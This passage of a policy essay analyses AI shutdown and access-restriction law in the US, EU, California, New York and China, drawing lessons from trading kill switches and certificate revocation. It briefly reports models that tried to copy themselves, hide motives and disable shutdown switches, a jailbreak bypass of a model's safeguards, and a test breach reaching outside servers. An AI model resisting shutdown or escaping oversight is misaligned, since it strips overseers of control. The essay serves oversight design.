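The bill also conflicts with military contracts. Anthropic has told courts that it can't disable Claude on the Pentagon's networks, and it had promised the Pentagon that it didn't have a kill switch. The bill has no exception for government networks, so, read literally, it could require Anthropic to build one.

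### Emergency orders, audits and appeals

The Department of Homeland Security could order the company to act once its secretary had consulted the commerce secretary and the head of national intelligence and concluded that there had been a "covered incident". The order must be proportionate to the incident and could go as far as a shutdown. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the weights and activity records, tell affected users, and confirm to the department that it has carried out the order.

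The department would then have to check that the company had complied, through an audit, activity data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is useful because a company can sincerely believe it has switched off a model that is still running somewhere. The department would also have to report to Congress on the incident and what it ordered. The Commerce letter had no such requirement.

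| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company asks the department to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order |
| Department answers | 5 days after the request |
| Company asks a federal appeals court for review | 60 days after the order |

An appeal to the department doesn't suspend the order, and if the department doesn't answer within five days, the company loses the appeal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the company knew it had to go to court, and the bill sets no deadline for the court.

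Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and a hearing. For a company that only just met the revenue test, 25 days of the higher fine would equal a year's revenue from the model. Companies would have 30 days to correct minor violations and technical defects without penalty. That grace period is sensible for a late form, but a model whose off switch fails because of a technical defect could do a lot of damage in 30 days.

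### Would the bill have applied in June?

The department can issue an emergency order only after a covered incident. All four kinds of covered incident exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

| Covered incident | Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 | Breach at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No | None reported |
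| Unintended behaviour causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | No | None reported |
| The system hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring | No | Unclear |
| The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend | Probably not | Probably, if the testing exclusion doesn't apply |

A reported safeguard bypass would almost certainly not be a covered incident. The definition is plainly about systems that act on their own, and Fable 5 did what Amazon's researchers asked when they tested it. A government lawyer might still argue that a jailbroken model is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Even criminals using the same bypass might not trigger an order until they had caused $100 million in damage.

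The bill's sponsors describe it as a response to both incidents and to models with "insufficient guardrails". The rules on company capabilities partly fit that description because they apply when there is only a risk, but the emergency power does not. In June, when officials wanted to prevent a harm they thought likely, this bill would have left them relying on the same export law.

Whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach is less certain. The breach began in a structured test, which suggests that its exclusion for testing applies, but it ended on another company's servers, which were not a controlled environment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to this exclusion and also notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while this test used an unreleased model. Congress could remove the doubt about the exclusion by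 specifying that it no longer applies once a model reaches outside systems.

The bill also wouldn't require companies to be able to restrict access by region or nationality. The department could perhaps include such a restriction in an emergency order, because its list of possible actions isn't exhaustive. But a company with all four required capabilities might still be unable to tell Americans from foreigners, and would then have to switch the model off for everyone again.

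### Where the bills stand

At the end of November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on November 18, wants to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass both houses by then, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

A separate Senate bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require developers to install a way for people to shut their systems down. Senator Rand Paul blocked it on September 16, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*.

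The Stop Rogue AI Act, a narrower proposal, may matter more for agents. It would direct NIST, the US standards institute, to develop standards for identifying and monitoring agents and for letting people grant and revoke their access (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Common standards would help people revoke credentials that an agent holds at other companies, which the model's host can't cancel alone.

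### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has rules for *general-purpose* models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, including through an API or the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can, where "necessary and appropriate", require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are formally "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

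The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the same meanings presumably apply to models. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while recall includes disabling it for those who already have it. A company that hosts a model might therefore only have to stop signing up Europeans under a withdrawal, but also have to cancel existing accounts under a recall. Restricting a model is more flexible and might mean keeping it available only to vetted organisations.

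An Article 93 measure would restrict access by market, not by nationality as the June letter did, so an American working in Paris would probably lose the model even though a French engineer in Boston could keep it. Companies could apply such a measure more easily, because they can check a user's location much faster than their nationality.

Before the Commission acts under Article 93, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises from that dialogue binding. The article doesn't set a deadline in hours or days. This deliberative procedure would work better against a provider that refuses to fix a known weakness than against an attack already under way.

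So far the AI Office has used only its mildest power. In late August it asked providers how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Unless' *Model access is a supply chain* (2026). The Commission didn't name the providers.

### The EU code of practice

The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help providers show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. That chapter applies to the most capable models, and its signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. If the risks become unacceptable, they must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The code also mentions limiting API access to vetted users and widening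 access gradually.

These commitments cover a model already in use, so they come closer to a duty to restrict access than most companies' own policies do. They leave the speed and the method to the company. The code is much more exact about reporting, as are the two main state laws in the US:

| Rule | Type of incident | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
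| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

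Even the shortest of these deadlines is too long to help contain a fast attack. Reports filed on these deadlines are useful for warning other companies and for finding out later what went wrong.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they must report those incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

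California's SB 53 doesn't require an off switch or let officials order a restriction. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, the state can fine companies up to $1 million for breaking their own published frameworks. It could fine a company that promised in its framework to restrict a dangerous model within an hour and then failed to, which gives companies a good reason to keep such promises vague.

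California's SB 53 probably would not have required a report of Amazon's bypass either. The critical safety incidents it covers mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped that ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53, though New York's reporting deadline is shorter and its fines reach $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires companies to be able to cut off selected users. State officials who want a running model restricted have to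 use other laws and persuade a court, as Florida's attorney general is trying to do with ChatGPT.

Congress may override parts of these laws. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill from July, would bar states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. On November 19, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead keep state laws more protective than the federal one. The sponsors had not released bill text matching the outline by the end of the month.

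### China's rules for public AI services

Chinese law already requires selective restrictions. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must take measures such as warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or ending that user's service. The provider must also keep records and report the case to the authorities. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model.

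Chinese officials can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. For services from abroad, the Cyberspace Administration of China can have other bodies take "technical measures", which could mean blocking the services at the network level. The Measures require providers to act promptly but set no deadline in hours.

These duties resemble the account and feature restrictions in the American bill, but they cover a much wider range of content. The Measures prohibit material that incites people to subvert state power or harms the country's image, so a Chinese provider must use the same controls to stop fraudsters and silence critics of the government.

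## What governments should require

No American or European AI law in force sets a time limit for cutting off a chosen group of users or requires a company to prove it can. Stock trading and web security have had similar requirements for years, and some of that experience applies to AI.

### Should companies have to build a switch?

A law could require AI companies to have an off switch without giving officials the power to use it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want companies to have the switch and officials to have that power. Moran argues that stewardship means making sure people can control the technology they build, according to Lieu's office. Lieu argued in August that Congress should act this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without permission (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

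Two days before the June letter, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's policy framework of the same name would limit this power to models with a significant risk of causing catastrophic harm. Rozenshtein thinks that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress must first set meaningful standards and a process.

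The best argument for requiring the capability is that Americans lost both models in June under an order aimed at foreigners. Companies also have too little reason to prepare, since most of the harm from a slow response falls on other people.

Hosts should have a switch even though a clever model may resist it, but they need to build it carefully. Semafor reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. A host can reduce this risk by putting the switch in the gateway, where the model has no access to it. That won't help if the model has copied its weights to somebody else's servers, so the host also has to protect the weights.

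Large companies could also use safety rules to burden smaller rivals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wants to protect its dominance. Exempting small companies and letting the rest choose their own methods would remove much of this problem. The case for requiring companies to have the ability to restrict access quickly and selectively then looks strong, though the power to order them to use it needs many more safeguards.

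### How trading firms stop their own software

A faulty trading program can send orders so fast that it may lose a great deal of money before anyone finds the cause. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 July 2016, usually called RTS 6, therefore requires firms that use trading programs to have *kill functionality*, the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets they use. Firms must also be able to cancel the orders of a single trader, desk or client, so they have to know who is responsible for each order.

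When a firm's clients pass their market access on to clients of their own, the firm must be able to tell the different flows of orders apart, but it doesn't need to know who is behind them. OpenAI's safety identifiers similarly help it tell an app's users apart without knowing who they are, but OpenAI only recommends them. A government could require identifiers like these in apps built on the most capable models.

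RTS 6 also requires firms to test their systems every year at twice the highest message traffic and trading volume of the previous six months, without affecting live trading. Firms must be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market. Their monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds, and regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times.

The American Market Access Rule puts more emphasis on who is responsible. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker that gives customers access to an exchange must have controls that reject orders above preset limits, and must keep them under its "direct and exclusive control". Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker may use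 another company's software, but must be able to adjust the controls in real time and can't rely only on the supplier's assurances.

An AI law could similarly make whoever runs the servers responsible for the switch. Amazon would be responsible for cutting off Claude on its cloud, even when the instruction came from Anthropic. Requiring the chief executive's signature would also give senior managers a personal reason to ask whether the switch works. These requirements wouldn't be enough by themselves, since Knight Capital lost its $460 million after the American rule took effect.

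AI companies have a harder job than trading firms in some ways. A trading firm mostly needs to stop its own software, whereas an AI company often has to stop strangers who are hiding their identity. Five-second alerts are feasible in trading because a computer can easily recognise an order that is far too large, but a request to find a flaw in a program could come from its owner or from a thief. Cancelling a trading firm's orders may cost it money, while cutting off access to an AI model could leave a hospital without software that its doctors use.

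### How web certificates are revoked

A web certificate helps a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates and must revoke faulty ones. If a site's owner hasn't replaced a faulty certificate before it is revoked, visitors may be unable to use the site.

Under the industry's rules, in *4.9.1.1 Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, an authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if, for example, it learns that it can't rely on its check of who controls a web address. It has five days for many less urgent faults. In *Revocation Timelines*, Wilson told the industry in May 2024 that authorities had recently missed the five-day deadline many times.

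Two months later DigiCert, a large certificate authority, found that it had left an underscore out of a code used to check who controlled web addresses. It had 24 hours to revoke 83,267 certificates but took five days, according to its incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024).

One customer, Alegeus, went to court, and about 20 hours after DigiCert sent its notice, a judge temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) lists the arguments for the order: that revocation would impede access to healthcare accounts and harm millions of consumers, that a week's delay would matter little, and that DigiCert had caused the problem and would lose nothing by waiting. The presentation notes that the court had not seen all the contract documents. The industry's rules require customers to accept immediate revocation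 in such cases.

Customers and browser makers had also been telling DigiCert about the danger to critical infrastructure. Less than an hour after the judge's order, it extended the deadline for everyone. It then tried to work out which customers needed more time. Because it had planned to refuse all delays, it had no list of exceptional cases, and customers reported so many that its staff couldn't review them. DigiCert gave up on sorting the cases and let customers who hadn't finished replacing their certificates keep them until August 3, though it thought most of these customers probably didn't qualify as exceptional. Some customers had never seen the notice, and others had thought the email was a scam.

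To avoid the same trouble, governments should require AI companies to keep a list of essential customers beforehand, with working contact details.

The deadline was also less strict than it looked. Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that it couldn't grant exceptions, but that this delay alone wouldn't lead to enforcement. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since tightened its policy. It grants no exceptions and requires authorities to warn customers not to use these certificates on systems that can't tolerate prompt revocation. If an authority repeatedly delays revocation without good reason, Firefox may stop trusting its certificates.

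Mozilla also required certificate authorities to plan for mass revocations. In July 2025 the rest of the industry adopted a similar rule, which requires yearly tests. Certificate issuers approved it by 29 votes to none, with one abstention, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025). *5.7.1.2 Mass Revocation Plans* requires each plan to include measurable thresholds for activating it, named roles and target times. A template in Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* suggests thresholds of 100 certificates or 1% of an authority's active ones.

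Certificates are much easier to revoke accurately than access to AI, because each has a serial number. Their owners can also replace them with equally good ones, whereas a customer who loses access to the best AI model may have no equal substitute. Browser makers can ruin a certificate authority by refusing to trust it, but no private body has that power over AI companies, so a government would need to impose penalties itself.

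### Setting limits for AI

The middle column below lists existing rules and proposals. The suggestions on the right are inferences from the two industries and from past AI incidents.

| Question | Existing rule or proposal | Further suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Which restrictions? | Accounts, users, patterns of use and whole models (Lieu and Moran) | Also single tools, endpoints and countries, and every fine-tuned version of a model |
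| How fast? | 24 hours or 5 days for certificates, "immediately" for trades | 15 minutes on the company's own servers, an hour at cloud partners |
| How much error? | No figure in either industry or in the AI proposals | Separate limits for targets missed and for other users cut off |
| What proof? | Yearly tests in both industries, an audit after each AI order (Lieu and Moran) | A yearly timed drill, with targets chosen by an outsider |
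| Who may order it? | Homeland Security (Lieu and Moran), the government after a third-party assessment (Amodei) | An official with a written finding from a technical agency |
| How does an order end? | Appeal to the department, then a court (Lieu and Moran) | Expiry after three days unless a court extends it |

The 15 minutes would allow three minutes to test the rule on a few servers, two to spread it to the rest, five for old permissions to expire and five to stop work in progress. Microsoft already promises to enforce a decision to disable an account within 15 minutes. Cloud partners need longer because somebody has to contact them, but Amazon took 36 minutes in June, which suggests that an hour is realistic.

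The law also has to define when a time limit starts and ends. DigiCert filed its first report at 2:17 am on July 29 but counted its 24 hours from 10:36 pm, more than 20 hours later, when it had identified the affected certificates. An AI company should have to record when it received the first signal and when it decided to act. The 15-minute limit would start only at the decision, since some misuse takes weeks to understand, but investigators could use the two times to see whether the company had put off deciding.

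Governments should measure the time taken up to the last wrongly served request, as for time to restrict. Mozilla's policy lets a published list of revoked certificates stay valid for up to ten days, so software with an old copy may keep accepting a certificate after the authority has revoked it. An AI company could similarly meet a deadline formally by changing a rule while some of its servers were still applying the old one.

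When a company has already identified the accounts to block, it seems reasonable to let it miss at most 1% of them and cut off at most 0.1% of other users. On a service with 100 million users, 0.1% is about 100,000 people, so anyone wrongly cut off needs a quick way to appeal. Fixed limits make less sense when an order targets an uncertain attribute such as ownership. In those cases, the company should have to estimate the errors and report them to officials before they decide whether to issue the order. An official who learns that an order would block two innocent people for every target may still want it for a bioweapons threat, but not for spam.

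### A timed drill or a prescribed design?

A government could prescribe the technology, for example by requiring a particular kind of flag or token. Inspectors could easily check for it, and companies would know exactly what to build. But the design might soon be out of date, and if every company used the same one, all their systems would share its flaws.

A *performance standard* instead sets the result and leaves the method to the company. The EU takes this approach to trading. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, explains that firms can combine switches with written procedures instead of using a single button or unified program, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

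Companies can prepare for a test they know is coming, or choose easy targets for it. In December 2024 Mozilla proposed a tougher test, in which each certificate authority would revoke 30 real, randomly chosen certificates a year within five days (Wilson, 2024, *MRSP 3.0*). Some authorities objected that their contracts didn't allow them to revoke a working certificate just for practice. Others asked why the number should be the same for an authority with a few certificates as for one with millions. Mike Shaver, a participant in the discussion, wanted an outside process to make the random selection, because authorities might otherwise draw again if they drew a major or stubborn customer's certificate.

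Mozilla dropped the idea, and the industry's final rule allows only tests that leave customers' active certificates alone. Such tests are safer but reveal less about whether customers could cope. AI companies can test on their live systems with less disruption, because they can restore a suspended account within minutes, while the owner of a revoked certificate has to install a new one.

An auditor could create test accounts that look like ordinary customers, including some at cloud partners, and give them open sessions, batch jobs and running agents. At a time the auditor chooses, the company would have to cut off some of these accounts and leave the rest alone. The 3/p rule from staged rollouts also gives the number of accounts needed, where p is the highest acceptable error rate. At 95% confidence, 300 target accounts without a miss would show that the switch misses no more than about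 1%. Showing that it wrongly cuts off no more than 0.1% of other accounts would take about 3,000 without an error. The tests have to be reasonably independent, since the auditor would learn little about other servers from 300 accounts on one. This drill tests only whether the switch works. To test whether the company can recognise real criminals, the auditor could run the company's rules on recorded traffic that experts have already labelled.

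Publishing every detail would help attackers. Mozilla's policy for certificate authorities is a sensible compromise. For audit periods starting from July 2027, each authority must obtain a detailed report on its controls, including how the auditor tested them and the results. Mozilla can demand the report but keeps it confidential. *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (Mozilla, 2026) presents the policy as a way to make authorities' operations easier to understand and audit. An AI regulator could receive a similar report and publish only the times and error rates.

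A few fixed requirements would still be useful alongside the drill. The company should ensure that the model cannot access the switch, record every use of the switch, and always have someone on duty whom the government can phone. These requirements would not tie companies to one design.

### Would nationality checks be proportionate?

If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, it could perhaps have kept Fable 5 online for Americans in June. A government might therefore want every AI company to collect this information in advance.

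Requiring identity checks for a public chatbot would be excessive. If 200 million of the people with access to Fable 5 each spent five minutes on a check, they would spend about 17 million hours in total, and the company or its contractor would hold a huge collection of identity documents. Many people don't have the right document. The checks would also do little against a foreign intelligence service, which can recruit an American or use a stolen account, and nothing against American criminals.

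Restrictions on dangerous capabilities, suspicious organisations or particular countries would usually deal with the threat more directly, and companies already have most of the information they need to apply them. Governments should base their orders on capability, organisation or country whenever they can.

Nationality checks are easier to justify for a model with very dangerous abilities and only a few hundred vetted customers. Each customer could confirm which of its staff are eligible, and auditors could check a sample. Even then, the government should have to explain why approving the organisation isn't enough. In June the government eventually decided that approving the organisation was enough, and let approved organisations' foreign employees use Mythos 5.

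### Who gives the order, and when it ends

After the June order, Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank, asked who decides when a threat is serious enough, on what quality of evidence and through what process. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, proposed a published threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. Mozilla had used an earlier Mythos model to fix 271 bugs in Firefox, so it had an interest in keeping such models available. But the proposals are reasonable even if the order was justified.

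A technical agency should have to put its finding in writing before an official can order a restriction. For a jailbreak, the finding should include a comparison with other available models, as in Anthropic's draft severity scale. If lives were in immediate danger, the agency could give a one-page preliminary finding and complete it the next day.

The AI Kill Switch Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, sets no expiry date for emergency orders. The June letter stayed in force for 18 days, until the Commerce Secretary withdrew it. With a three-day limit, the government would have had to persuade a judge by June 15 or let the order lapse. Courts can work that fast. Alegeus, for example, got its order on the day it asked. But courts can make mistakes when they hear only one side, so the judge should hear from both the government and the company, in private if the evidence is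 secret. The judge should also have an independent technical adviser.

Under a three-day limit, a dangerous model could in theory come back online because a court was slow. The law could let a judge extend the order briefly while considering the case. The company could also choose to keep the model offline.

### Political misuse

If access is easy to restrict, officials could restrict it to punish a company or silence its customers. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called the June order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the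 order. This makes it understandable to suspect a political motive but doesn't prove one, since officials also had Amazon's findings to worry about.

Supporters of a new law can reply that the government shut down two models without one. A statute with a threshold and a time limit could make abuse harder than it is now. This is a good argument for replacing the export powers, but a weaker one for adding new powers alongside them, because officials could then choose whichever had fewer safeguards.

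Selective switches make justified shutdown orders less harmful, but they also make abusive ones easier to get away with. The June shutdown hurt so many people that security experts, customers and foreign governments objected. An order to cut off one newspaper or charity would hurt far fewer people and might go almost unnoticed.

Narrow orders to restrict access need at least as much disclosure as broad ones. The government should have to tell the affected customer promptly, unless a judge agrees that this would ruin an investigation. It should also have to publish every order within a fixed time. If it treats models with the same dangerous ability differently, it should have to explain why. The law should forbid orders based on a customer's lawful political speech.

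### Foreign customers

Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded to the June order by warning that a nation dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight", as Just Security reports. The US government has the same worry about its own suppliers. A presidential memorandum from earlier that month requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

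Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, compare restrictions on AI to those on satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect repeated restrictions on AI to drive customers away similarly. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a backup.

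These alternatives have drawbacks. In a July test by British and American government institutes, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 couldn't use any of 41 browser-engine flaws to run its own code, while the best closed models averaged about 20. A defender who switched to it would have had a weaker tool. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could also restrict future models. But nobody can remotely withdraw a copy that a hospital already runs on its own computers, so a weaker model may be worth keeping for emergencies.

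More selective access controls could reassure foreign customers or worry them more. If the US government could cut off one suspicious organisation, it would have less reason to cut off everyone abroad. But it could also cut off one country without hurting American customers, which would make a threat to do so more believable.

The United States could reduce this fear by giving foreign customers the same notice and right to challenge an order as American customers. It could also promise allied countries that their hospitals and cyber defenders would keep access unless they were part of the threat. A promise in a statute or treaty would be more reliable than one from a single administration. Some governments would probably still build their own systems, as Europe did with Galileo despite its long alliance with the United States.
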